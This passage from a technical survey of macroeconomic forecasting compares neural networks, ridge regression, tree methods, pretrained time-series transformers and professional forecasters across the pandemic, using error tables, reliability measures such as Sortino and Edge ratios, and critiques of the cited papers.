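Among the nonlinear methods, macroeconomic random forests reacted best to the first shock. For total hours worked one month ahead, the version with four factors had an RMSE 16% below the autoregression's over the full period, compared with only 3% below up to 2019. The network had been among the best models of hours before the pandemic, with an RMSE 5% below the autoregression's, but over the full period its RMSE was 2% above. Its forecasts hardly carried the spring collapse forward. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues think this is probably because the network, unlike the macroeconomic forest, has no explicit linear part. Networks can predict a fall deeper than any in their training data, which ordinary forests cannot, but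 this network did not do so.

The forests' success was also limited. Three months ahead, the same four-factor version forecast hours with an RMSE 59% above the autoregression's, and the two-factor version's RMSE was more than twice the autoregression's. A linear part lets a model project a collapse forward, which improves forecasts while the collapse continues but makes them worse once the economy rebounds. An ordinary random forest with moving averages can't extrapolate this way, which may have helped make it the most accurate of the 20 models for employment three months ahead over the full period.

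The training data contained only one recession, that of 2008, when output and house prices fell together. Most of the data-rich models therefore forecast a housing slump in 2020, which did not happen. In one-month forecasts of the housing component of the retail price index from January 2020 on, the neural network's RMSE was nearly three times the autoregression's, and ridge regression's was almost eight times as large as the autoregression's. A macroeconomic forest that used only six past values of the index beat the autoregression by 27%, although not at longer horizons. An economist could have said in April 2020 that this was not a housing crisis, but the models had no data from which to infer it.

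Results for this recession depend on the target and the horizon. Certain macroeconomic forests succeeded in forecasting hours worked one month ahead, and ordinary forests succeeded in forecasting employment three months ahead. The neural network did not succeed, though it did avoid the worst failures of some linear models.

### What a few extreme months do to estimates and scores

After a shock like that of 2020, the forecaster has to decide what to do with the data it leaves behind. Take a regression of next month's employment growth on this month's, with 250 ordinary months in which the predictor has mean zero and variance 1 and the slope is 0.5. Now add one month in which employment growth was −20, followed by a rebound of +4. The least-squares slope becomes

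$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t}{\sum_t x_t^2} = \frac{250\times 0.5 + (-20)\times 4}{250 + (-20)^2} = \frac{45}{650} = 0.07$$

One month out of 251 pulls the estimated slope close to zero, even though the relation held in the other 250. A ridge penalty does not help, since it shrinks the slope further.

Unlike a linear model, a network or a tree can fit an extreme month separately, using a hidden unit that switches on only at extreme values or a single split, without changing the slope for ordinary months. A network estimated on data that include the pandemic may therefore beat a linear model for years afterwards, even if it has found no nonlinearity that matters in normal times. But the extreme month also interferes with the network's training. In the example, it raises the predictor's standard deviation from 1 to 1.6, so standardising squeezes the ordinary months into a narrower range.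 If the extreme month falls in the validation sample, it can also dominate the choice of penalty and architecture.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the extreme months, which restores the slope of 0.5 in the example. Schorfheide and Song, whom Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cite, did this in 2020 when they estimated a linear system of monthly and quarterly US series. In a direct forecast, however, an extreme month appears in many rows. If the outcome is average growth over the next 12 months and the predictors include 12 lags, the month is part of the outcome in 12 rows and a predictor in 12 more. Removing it entirely means dropping 24 rows, or two years of data.

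Down-weighting is gentler. The forecaster minimises

$$\sum_t \frac{(y_t - x_t\beta)^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is larger in turbulent months. If the extreme month has 400 times the normal variance, its weight falls to 1/400 and the estimated slope is again 0.50. The changing error variance in Hauzenberger and colleagues' Bayesian networks works in this way, and the model estimates the weights itself. A loss that grows in proportion to the error, such as the pinball loss, also limits the influence of a single bad outcome, though not of an extreme predictor value.

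Under both remedies, the model has to extrapolate if another shock of that size comes, because the discarded months are the only evidence of how the economy responds to one. Both remedies also help the linear model more than the network, which could have isolated the extreme months anyway. Whether a network beats ridge regression after 2020 can therefore depend on a data-cleaning decision unrelated to either method.

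Scoring raises the same problem, since one miss of 20 points adds as much to the sum of squared errors as 400 misses of one point. In the British results for production one month ahead, the RMSE relative to the autoregression over 2008 to 2020 was 0.82 for ridge regression and 0.87 for the network. Leaving out 2008 to 2010, which includes the whole financial crisis, changes these figures by at most 0.01. Leaving out only 2020 raises both to 0.97, so most of the measured gain over the autoregression comes from less than a year of data.

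Including 2020 in the test sample can also reverse the models' ranking. For employment three months ahead, ridge regression with moving averages was the most accurate of all the models up to 2019, with errors 10% smaller than the network's. When the test includes 2020, the network's errors are 20% smaller than the ridge model's. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also published a table for the pandemic months alone, but its figures for employment and output are identical to those for 2011 to 2020, so for these series only the comparison of samples with and without 2020 is informative.

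## The 2026 contest: forecasts before and after the pandemic

In two papers from May 2026, Goulet Coulombe excludes the worst pandemic quarters and scores the same models separately on the years before and after them. *LGB+* tests the boosting method of that name, and *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* evaluates forecasts on reliability as well as accuracy. Both papers include the same exercise on quarterly US data, and their appendices list the errors of a neural network next to those of a ridge regression with access to the same database.

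### One exercise, two test windows

The targets are GDP growth, the unemployment rate, industrial production, housing starts, consumer price inflation and the term spread, each forecast one, two and four quarters ahead. The predictors are four lags of each FRED-QD series, moving averages of each series over two, four and eight quarters, and four lags of each of four principal components. If all 248 series are used, there are about 1,700 predictors and fewer than 190 quarters of training data for the first forecasts.

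The benchmark is an autoregression with four lags. The factor model adds two lags of the four principal components to this benchmark, without a penalty, while the ridge regression uses the full set of predictors with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The nonlinear models are kernel ridge regression, a random forest, the boosted-tree program LightGBM, two versions of LGB+, and a neural network. The network has three layers of 400 ReLU units and is regularised by dropout and early stopping. The comparison also includes the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) for every target except the term spread.

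The first test window runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, which is 51 quarters. The second runs from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2025, which is 17 quarters. For GDP, unemployment and industrial production, the second window starts a year later and has 13 quarters, because the swings of 2020 still distorted their growth rates in 2021.

According to the notes to one of the published forecasts, the training data also exclude the six quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021, but the predictors still include pandemic data. For example, a forecast for early 2022 that uses an eight-quarter moving average draws on data from the spring of 2020. Goulet Coulombe re-estimated the models only every two years, so they were slow to adapt.

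The two papers' relative RMSEs match for every model except TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial data. For post-pandemic forecasts of unemployment a year ahead, TabPFN's relative RMSE is 1.08 in *LGB+* and 0.77 in the other paper, so its results for that period should be treated with caution.

### The network against ridge regression

The table gives RMSEs relative to the autoregression, first for 2007 to 2019 and then for 2022 to early 2025.

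| Target and quarters ahead | Network | Ridge | Factor model | Kernel ridge | LGB+ | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | 0.89 → 1.14 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 1.49 | 0.84 → 1.11 | 0.91 → 1.07 | 0.90 → 1.20 |
| GDP, 2 | 1.08 → 1.28 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 1.43 → 1.38 | 1.04 → 1.15 | 1.10 → 1.17 | 0.93 → 1.31 |
| GDP, 4 | 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.97 → 0.66 | 1.20 → 1.03 | 0.94 → 0.67 | 1.04 → 0.61 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
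| Unemployment, 1 | 0.94 → 1.41 | 1.04 → 1.14 | 0.89 → 1.94 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 0.67 → 1.39 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 2 | 0.90 → 1.29 | 0.99 → 1.02 | 0.94 → 1.97 | 1.32 → 2.56 | 0.71 → 1.69 | 0.94 → 0.92 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.95 → 0.59 | 1.07 → 1.98 | 1.30 → 2.00 | 0.87 → 1.56 | 0.91 → 0.49 |
| Industrial production, 1 | 0.99 → 1.61 | 1.12 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 2.56 | 1.06 → 1.36 | 1.01 → 0.97 | 1.21 → 0.89 |
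| Industrial production, 2 | 0.91 → 1.41 | 0.97 → 0.85 | 1.13 → 1.99 | 1.02 → 1.22 | 1.05 → 0.94 | 1.05 → 0.78 |
| Industrial production, 4 | 1.00 → 1.13 | 0.95 → 0.63 | 1.22 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.58 | 1.07 → 0.97 | 1.02 → 0.68 |

Before the pandemic, the network was more accurate than ridge in seven of the nine cases, but its errors were only about 3% smaller on average. Afterwards, ridge was more accurate in eight of the nine, and the network's errors were about 36% larger on average. Both averages are based on the ratio of the network's RMSE to ridge's, so they do not depend on the autoregression's accuracy.

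For GDP one quarter ahead, the network's squared error was 21% below the autoregression's in the first window, and ridge's was 17% below. In the second window, ridge's squared error was still 11% below the autoregression's, while the network's was 31% above. But ridge's mean absolute error in the second window was 10% higher than the autoregression's, so its gain in squared error must come from avoiding a few large misses.

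Before the pandemic, the network beat the autoregression for unemployment at all three horizons, while ridge did so only at two and four quarters. After the pandemic, the network's RMSE for GDP a year ahead was 40% below the autoregression's, compared with 34% for ridge. The random forest (35%) and LGB+ (39%) made similar gains, so the autoregression's forecasts were probably just poor. For unemployment a year ahead in the same period, the network improved on the autoregression by 18%, far less than ridge (41%) or the professional forecasters (51%).

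The factor model is also linear, and after the pandemic it did worse than the network in eight of the nine cases, so Goulet Coulombe's results favour ridge regression rather than linear models in general. The kernel method, which had reduced errors for unemployment a year ahead in the experiments on monthly data, forecast unemployment badly in both windows. The earlier version used past unemployment and a few factors. With a much larger set of predictors, most past dates may differ from the present by about the same amount, which would make it hard for a kernel to pick out the most similar ones.

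The reversal between the network and ridge did not occur for every target. For inflation, the network had the lower RMSE at all three horizons in both windows. Two quarters ahead, its RMSE was 0.80 before the pandemic and 1.01 after it, compared with 0.91 and 1.24 for ridge. For housing starts, ridge was more accurate throughout.

### How much thirteen quarters can establish

Only one of the 36 comparisons of the network or ridge with the autoregression in the table above reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96 on the Diebold–Mariano test. It is for ridge's year-ahead forecasts of industrial production after the pandemic, with a statistic of 2.50. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 36 tests of equally good models.

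None of the published tests compares the network with ridge directly, but their results put an upper limit on the test statistic for that comparison. Dividing a model's average gain by its test statistic gives the standard error of that gain. For GDP one quarter ahead after the pandemic, this is 0.31/0.59 = 0.53 for the network and 0.11/0.48 = 0.23 for ridge. The standard error of the difference between them is smallest if their gains are perfectly correlated, in which case it is 0.53 − 0.23 = 0.30. The test statistic for ridge's lead of 0.42 is therefore at most 1.4. The same calculation gives a limit below 1.96 in every other case except industrial production a year ahead, though the limit for GDP two quarters ahead is only just below 1.96.

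Gains and losses also come in runs. The network's results for GDP one quarter ahead had a correlation of 0.49 from one quarter to the next. If that correlation fades geometrically, 13 quarters contain about as much information as four or five independent ones. The published autocorrelation for a random forest's forecasts of unemployment a year ahead is 1.08, which is impossible for an ordinary correlation and suggests how imprecise estimates from such a short sample can be. The nine cases also do not independently confirm each other, because they all cover the same three years, in which an expected recession did not happen.

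A related exercise, which Goulet Coulombe reanalyses in the paper on risk, gives some support. It compares an ordinary two-layer network with a Bayesian linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. For GDP a year ahead, the network's relative RMSE was 0.88 in a sample ending in 2019 and 1.46 in one ending in 2022 that leaves out 2020. The linear model's figures were 0.91 and 0.95. For unemployment a year ahead in the longer sample, the relative RMSE was 2.20 for the network and 0.70 for the linear model.

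But a different kind of network, the hemisphere neural network, did well there. It has separate blocks for the expected outcome and its uncertainty, and its forecast combines fits to 1,000 subsamples of the data. In the longer sample, its relative RMSEs were 0.85 for GDP and 0.70 for unemployment a year ahead. So networks do not necessarily break down. Heavy averaging may prevent the breakdown, but the two networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

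Evidence from Singapore also points to limits on the case for ridge regression. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) compares estimates of current-quarter GDP growth from penalised linear models, neural networks and other methods. Ridge and the elastic net performed best during the pandemic but markedly worse after it, which shows that ridge can also become less accurate when the regime changes. The decline is relative to their own unusually good pandemic results, so it does not show that networks overtook them. Estimating the current quarter is also easier than forecasting a year ahead.

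### What the linear and tree parts of LGB+ contribute

LGB+ can show which kind of relation produced a forecast. Each step adds the winner of a contest between a small tree and a regression on the predictor most correlated with the remaining errors, so the final forecast is an exact sum,

$$\hat y = f^{\text{lin}}(x) + f^{\text{tree}}(x)$$

where the first term collects all the linear updates and the second all the trees. Many small linear updates of this kind approximate the lasso, so the linear part is regularised too.

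LGB+ had its best result before the pandemic for unemployment one quarter ahead, with a relative RMSE of 0.67, compared with 0.86 for ordinary boosted trees, 0.94 for the network and 1.04 for ridge. Goulet Coulombe writes that the hybrid approach consistently beats ordinary boosted trees, but the published figures support this only for short horizons. Before the pandemic, LGB+ beat ordinary boosted trees on four of the six targets and tied on the other two at one quarter ahead, beat them on three at two quarters, and lost on all six at four quarters.

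To find out which predictors mattered, Goulet Coulombe shuffled the values of one series across dates and measured the change in mean squared error (MSE):

$$VI = 100 \times \frac{MSE_{\text{shuffled}} - MSE_{\text{original}}}{MSE_{\text{original}}}$$

Shuffling the series in the linear part alone, and then in the trees alone, gives a separate score for each part. A score of 20 means that the forecasts get 20% worse without the information in that series, and a negative score means that they get better.

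Before the pandemic, forecasts one quarter ahead relied mostly on the linear part of the model. Past industrial production accounted for roughly 60% of the reduction in squared error when forecasting industrial production, almost entirely through the linear part. New claims for unemployment benefits predicted unemployment linearly, as expected, since people file claims before they appear in the unemployment statistics. Past unemployment contributed through both the linear and nonlinear parts, which fits its tendency to jump in recessions and fall slowly afterwards.

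The most useful predictors of unemployment two quarters ahead were financial. Banks' willingness to lend mattered most and contributed through the linear part of the model, while share prices contributed through the trees and house prices through both. This agrees with the experiments on monthly data, in which nonlinearity helped little at short horizons and more at longer ones. The split between the linear part and the trees is only rough, because a series of small trees can also approximate a straight line.

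For the version of LGB+ that alternates between trees and linear updates, Goulet Coulombe also rewrote individual forecasts as weighted sums of past outcomes. In the second quarter of 2009, the model forecast a rise in unemployment of 0.98 points, and the actual rise was 1.03. The most recent four quarters had a total weight of 0.35, mostly from the linear part, which extrapolated the current slump. The next most influential year, which began in late 1974 during an earlier recession, had a weight of 0.24, with contributions from both the trees and the linear part.

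### The recession that did not come

After US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, several familiar warnings of a recession appeared, including an inverted yield curve, in which short-term interest rates exceed long-term ones. The Star's *US recession prediction likely to be wrong* (2023) reports that the finance professor Campbell Harvey's version of this indicator had preceded all eight recessions since 1968 without a false alarm, but that Harvey thought it was wrong this time. Econlib's *Lessons from a non recession* reports that most economists expected a recession in 2023, which turned out to be a boom year, and that the curve had by then been inverted for 589 days.

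Eight successes are limited evidence that an indicator is reliable. If the signals were independent, an indicator that fails 31% of the time would have a 5% chance of being right eight times in a row. A model trained on the same history has no more recessions to learn from than Harvey did, and no evidence in its data that 2022 might be different.

Goulet Coulombe reports that false recession signals recurred across the measures of real activity, and that only the professional forecasters avoided predicting a recession. Ordinary boosted trees forecast a large jump in unemployment that never happened. LGB+ made a smaller version of the same mistake in its forecasts one quarter ahead.

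The linear signals were also misleading. Production of nondurable materials, such as paper and chemicals, usually contracts sharply before a recession. It gave the same signal after the pandemic, while supply chains were still disrupted, and its score in the linear part of the industrial production forecast turned negative. The score for consumer spending on services also turned negative. Many predictors that had been reliable before 2020 worsened forecasts of unemployment two quarters ahead.

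Such a false alarm can increase a flexible model's errors more, for the same reason that a true alarm can reduce them more. Suppose unemployment rose by 1.5 points every time the warning signs looked this bad in the past. A model with a sharp threshold then forecasts a rise of 1.5 points, while a heavily shrunken linear model might forecast 0.5. If a recession comes and unemployment rises by 1.5 points again, their errors are 0 and 1 point. If unemployment stays flat, the errors are 1.5 and 0.5. The threshold model has the lower expected squared error only if the chance of a recession is above two thirds. This could explain why the network was slightly more accurate than ridge in a window that includes 2008 and much less accurate after 2022. It remains a conjecture, because Goulet Coulombe did not break down the network's forecasts as he did those of LGB+.

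Linear signals hurt LGB+, but ridge, which is entirely linear, did well, probably because the two methods regularise differently. LGB+ selects linear predictors one at a time, so a series such as materials production can end up with a large weight. Ridge spreads its weight over all the predictors, so one misleading series does less damage.

Nonlinear signals were sometimes right, as with the housing slowdown after 2022. The alternating version of LGB+ forecast housing starts one quarter ahead with an RMSE 17% below the autoregression's. Building permits, its main linear predictor before the pandemic, now made its forecasts worse. The trees offset this by using the ratio of inventories to sales and a measure of job vacancies relative to unemployment, and corporate bond rates helped through both the linear part and the trees. The neural network had no such offsetting gains and did 13% worse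 than the autoregression.

### Scoring reliability as well as accuracy

A central bank may prefer a model with modest, steady gains to one that is more accurate on average but occasionally fails badly. Goulet Coulombe therefore borrows measures from finance that treat the gain over the autoregression in each quarter as the return on an investment. If $r_t$ is again the autoregression's squared error minus the model's, with average $\bar r$ over $T$ quarters, then

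$$\text{Sharpe} = \frac{\bar r}{s_r}, \qquad \text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min(r_t,0)^2}}$$

where $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the gains. The forecast Sharpe ratio penalises all variation, including unusually large gains. The forecast Sortino ratio penalises only the quarters in which the model does worse than the autoregression.

In this invented example, two models have the same average gain.

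| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average | Sharpe | Sortino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Model B | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Model A is steadier and has the higher Sharpe ratio. Model B loses more often, but its losses are small and most of its variation comes from one large gain, so it has the higher Sortino ratio. A forecaster who mainly wants to avoid large losses would choose Model B.

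For unemployment one quarter ahead before the pandemic, LGB+ cut the squared error by 55% and the random forest by only 27%, yet the forest had the higher Sharpe ratio, 0.80 against 0.69. LGB+ had a much higher Sortino ratio, 7.73 against 2.84, because its results varied largely through big gains, which the Sortino ratio doesn't count as risk.

The published ratios seem to be twice what the formulas give. Some Sortino ratios are below −1, which the formula does not allow. Goulet Coulombe probably converted the ratios to annual terms, as is usual in finance. Doubling every ratio does not change the ranking of the models.

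A negative Sortino ratio shows only that a model did worse than the autoregression on average. If two models lose 1 point on average, and the root mean square of their losses is 2 for one and 4 for the other, their ratios are −0.5 and −0.25, so the model with the worse failures gets the better score.

### Networks against professional forecasters

The next table gives the Sortino ratios before and after the pandemic.

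| Target and quarters ahead | Network | Ridge | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | 1.09 → −0.44 | 1.01 → 0.62 | 1.80 → −0.79 |
| GDP, 2 | −0.44 → −0.66 | 0.43 → 0.62 | 1.46 → −0.86 |
| GDP, 4 | 0.44 → 2.47 | 0.51 → 4.84 | 1.97 → 2.25 |
| Unemployment, 1 | 0.33 → −0.58 | −0.21 → −0.38 | −0.20 → −0.40 |
| Unemployment, 2 | 0.61 → −0.51 | 0.22 → −0.07 | 1.73 → 0.29 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.51 → 0.63 | 1.03 → 6.01 | 2.16 → 6.50 |
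| Industrial production, 1 | 0.06 → −0.62 | −0.44 → 0.20 | −0.51 → 1.05 |
| Industrial production, 2 | 0.72 → −0.66 | 0.39 → 1.55 | −0.48 → 1.81 |
| Industrial production, 4 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 1.53 → 8.09 | −0.33 → 4.93 |

Goulet Coulombe concludes that models can often beat the professionals on average accuracy, but that matching their reliability is much harder. For unemployment a year ahead before the pandemic, for example, the network's squared error was 18% lower than the autoregression's and the professionals' was 16% lower, but the network's Sortino ratio was 0.51 and the professionals' was 2.16. For GDP one quarter ahead, the network again had a slightly larger average gain and a clearly lower Sortino ratio than the professionals.

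The professionals' record is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Before the pandemic, they were less accurate than the autoregression on industrial production at every horizon and on unemployment one quarter ahead. After it, they avoided predicting a recession but were still less accurate on GDP one and two quarters ahead. The two post-pandemic results are compatible. A forecaster who sees a 55% chance that output shrinks by 1% and a 45% chance that it grows by 2% will forecast the average, growth of 0.35%. That forecast avoids predicting a recession but is far too low if output grows by 2%.

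Ridge was the most consistent of the three. It beat the autoregression in both windows in six of the nine cases, while the professionals did so in three and the network in two.

Another of Goulet Coulombe's measures, the Edge Ratio, suggests how ridge managed this. For each quarter it compares a model's loss $L_t$ with $L_t^*$, the smallest loss among all its rivals:

$$\text{Edge} = (M-1)\,\frac{\sum_t \max(L_t^* - L_t,\,0)}{\sum_t \max(L_t - L_t^*,\,0)}$$

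$M$ is the number of models, and a value near 1 would be expected if all of them were equally informative. After the pandemic, ridge's Edge Ratio was at most 0.03 in eight of the nine cases. Ridge was almost never the best model of the quarter, and it succeeded by avoiding large errors. A forecast that always stays close to the historical average would have a similar profile and do well in calm years. The contest includes no such constant forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of ridge's success after 2022 came from useful signals and how much from staying close to the average.

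Before the pandemic, the network had the highest Edge Ratios of all the models for industrial production, at 2.12 one quarter ahead and 2.78 two quarters ahead. However, its RMSE one quarter ahead was only 1% below the autoregression's. It beat every rival by a wide margin in some quarters and lost most of that advantage in others. The professional forecasters' Edge Ratio for GDP rose from 0.08 one quarter ahead to 1.10 four quarters ahead, which suggests that their judgement adds most at the longer horizon.

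The models and the professionals worked with different information. Goulet Coulombe delayed 37 slowly published series by one quarter so that the models would not use figures before their release. But the models' forecasts for the years before 2018 must still draw on revised data, which the professionals did not have. Revisions made little difference to accuracy in the inflation tests of Agyekum and Obese, however. The professionals could use news and judgement that no database contains.

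*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) compares a neural network's forecasts of average inflation over the next twelve months with those in the twelve quarterly SPF surveys from 2021 to 2023, using estimates from the first month of each survey quarter. The network was much closer to the outcome while inflation was rising, but the professionals anticipated the fall better. In Goulet Coulombe's contest, the ordinary network's RMSE for inflation after the pandemic was 19% lower than the professionals' one quarter ahead and 22% lower two quarters ahead, but 7% higher a year ahead. Both comparisons cover the same surge in prices, so they are not independent evidence about how networks would do in the next one.

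## Training on more data: many countries and pretrained networks

In most of the comparisons so far, the networks learned from a few hundred months or quarters of one country's history. Their weak record could be due to the short sample rather than to the networks themselves. If so, they should overtake linear models once both have much more data. Economists have looked for that data in other countries' statistics and in huge collections of time series that mostly have nothing to do with economics.

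### Fifty countries instead of one

In *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, Fen and Undavia (2022) forecast US GDP growth one to five quarters ahead with models trained on data from 50 countries. The predictors are past GDP growth, consumption growth and unemployment. They pool the data by estimating a single set of coefficients for all countries, as if every observation came from the same economy. Pooling raises the training sample from 211 quarters to 2,581. The test period runs from the last quarter of 2008, the worst of the financial crisis, to the first quarter of 2020.

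The main linear benchmark is a regression on four lags of each of the three series. The network has about 17,000 parameters and passes the inputs through extra layers into a gated recurrent unit, the type that did best in Chung's recession forecasts. A direct connection from inputs to output lets the network reproduce a linear model with one lag. Fen and Undavia also used a program that tries many machine-learning methods and keeps the one that does best in cross-validation. The table gives RMSEs.

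| Model | Training data | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 5 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, four lags | US | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Linear, four lags | 50 countries | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Recurrent network | US | 3.46 | 3.37 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Recurrent network | 50 countries | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Automatic choice | 50 countries | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
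| Factor model | US, 248 series | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| SPF median | – | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.65 |

With US data alone, the network's RMSE was on average about 7% higher than the linear model's, but with pooled data it was about 1% lower. The short US sample therefore hurt the network's forecasts, but pooling only made them about as accurate as the linear model's. A 1% gap over 46 quarters could easily be chance.

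Fen and Undavia emphasise larger improvements. Pooling cut RMSE by 12% on average for simple linear models, by 23% for the network, and by 24% for a structural model, which derives its equations from assumptions about households and firms. These figures compare each model with itself, so they measure the benefit of pooling, not of flexibility. The structural model was also weak before pooling. Fen and Undavia estimated it without the Bayesian priors of the original version, which forecast better than theirs did with or without pooling.

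The automatic program beat the pooled linear model by 17% at one quarter and 8% at two, but it used boosted trees at those horizons. At five quarters it chose a deep network, whose RMSE was 2.61 against the linear model's 2.63. A factor model with 248 US series and no foreign data matched or beat the recurrent network up to three quarters ahead. The network was at a disadvantage because Fen and Undavia trained it only once, on data from before the test period, but re-estimated the linear models as new data arrived. They did not include a ridge regression, and they used revised data throughout.

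Pooling cut the linear model's RMSE by 17%, much more than the least-squares formula given earlier would suggest. By that formula, 12 predictors and 211 quarters add only 6% to the noise variance, or 3% to the RMSE. Much of the gain probably came from using more recent data, since most of the foreign series are recent while the US sample reaches back decades. When Fen and Undavia dropped all data from before 1995, which mainly removed 140 to 190 US quarters, the structural model forecast at least as well as with the full pooled sample. Simple linear models trained on every country except the United States kept about 79% of the gain from pooling. Recent foreign data may therefore be more useful than old domestic data for forecasting after a lasting change in the domestic economy.

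However, pooling adds less information than one would expect from the count of 2,581, because countries share many of their shocks. A network with 17,000 parameters still has too little data, so the experiment does not show how well it could forecast with a large sample.

### How pretrained forecasting networks work

Developers of pretrained forecasting networks give up on finding enough economic data and train on almost anything that comes as a time series: electricity use, web traffic, retail sales, weather and simulated series. In a typical training step, they hide the end of a series, let the network forecast it from the rest, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this with other series until the forecasts stop improving. The weights $\theta$ then stay fixed. To forecast US unemployment, a user supplies its history and gets

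$$(\hat y_{T+1},\dots,\hat y_{T+h}) = f_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T)$$

without estimating anything on US data. This is called zero-shot forecasting.

Most of these networks first rescale the series, so that payrolls in millions and interest rates in per cent have similar ranges. They then cut it into patches of consecutive observations and pass the patches to a transformer, the architecture behind chatbots. Its central operation, attention, gives each earlier patch a score $s_j$ for its relevance to the current one and turns the scores into weights:

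$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The network combines information from the patches in these proportions and repeats the operation over many layers. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with kernel regression, which also weights past observations by their similarity to the present. In kernel regression the forecaster chooses the measure of similarity, whereas a transformer learns it from the training series and computes new weights for every history it receives.

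A pretrained network can be highly nonlinear without having found any nonlinearity in the economy. Consider a series with mean zero. A forecaster who estimates a first-order autoregression by least squares predicts

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \frac{\sum_t y_t\, y_{t-1}}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2}\; y_T$$

This is a linear model, but the forecast is a nonlinear function of the history, because the history also determines the coefficient. A network with fixed weights has to estimate the coefficient internally, so it could use all its nonlinearity to reproduce a well-regularised linear model. If it forecasts better than a linear model, it may simply have learned a better way to estimate linear relations from short samples.

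Pretraining could also help with structural breaks. One country's history contains too few breaks for a network to learn a good rule for how quickly to discount old data after a break. A network trained on millions of series, many with sudden shifts, can learn how much weight to usually give recent surprises. That rule will suit macroeconomic data only to the extent that macroeconomic breaks resemble those in the training series. A network given only the past values of one series also can't use credit or housing data to anticipate a break.

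TabPFN applies the same idea to tables instead of time series. Hollmann and co-authors introduced it in 2022. They generated millions of artificial tables, each with its own random relations between columns, and trained a transformer to predict missing outcomes in them. The training loss for an outcome $y$ with predictors $x$ is $-\ln q(y \mid x, D)$, where $D$ holds the other rows of the table and $q$ is the probability the network assigns. The average loss is lowest when $q$ equals the correct probability given $D$, so the network learns to approximate a Bayesian forecast whose prior is the program that generated the tables. To forecast, the trained network takes the whole training sample, say 190 quarters of predictors and outcomes, together with today's predictors, and returns a forecast in one pass. The forecaster first has to turn the series into rows of lagged values, and the order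 of the rows carries no information unless the date is one of the columns. The two papers by Goulet Coulombe that report TabPFN's relative RMSEs on US data give different values.

### Output and jobs in 120 US series

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, tested six families of pretrained networks on 120 monthly series from FRED-MD. Despite the paper's title, these are forecasting networks, not chatbots. The main test covers 1985 to 2019, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead.

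The strongest linear benchmark is a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which predicts each series from six lags of all 120 series, using 721 coefficients per equation. Priors pull these coefficients towards a simple model in which each series depends at most on its own latest value, much as ridge regression pulls coefficients towards zero. The comparison also includes a factor model with one common factor and a small neural network trained separately on each series. This network has one hidden layer, 12 lags as inputs and a ridge-type penalty. Its forecast is the average over several training runs.

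Of the six pretrained families, only Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos were competitive with the benchmark, a first-order autoregression. The others were worse or erratic, and Lag-Llama's RMSE for one series was more than seven times the benchmark's. The table gives relative RMSEs for three central series. The targets are single-month growth in payrolls and in production, and the level of the unemployment rate.

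| Target | Months ahead | BVAR | Factor model | Network per series | Moirai | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Payroll employment | 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Payroll employment | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Industrial production | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
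| Industrial production | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Unemployment rate | 3 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment rate | 12 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The pretrained networks did best on payrolls one month ahead, where TimesFM's RMSE was about 6% below the factor model's. For unemployment, the factor model was best or tied for best at every horizon. A single month's growth in payrolls or production is close to unpredictable a year ahead, so almost all the RMSE ratios for those two series at 12 months are close to 1.

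Pretraining improved on the small network trained on each series alone, mostly for unemployment. Carriero and colleagues found that this network got much worse as series became more persistent, and the unemployment rate is very persistent. The network's published figures need some caution, though, because one table gives it a relative RMSE of 3.08 for weekly hours a year ahead, while another gives 1.42 as its highest ratio for any of the 120 series.

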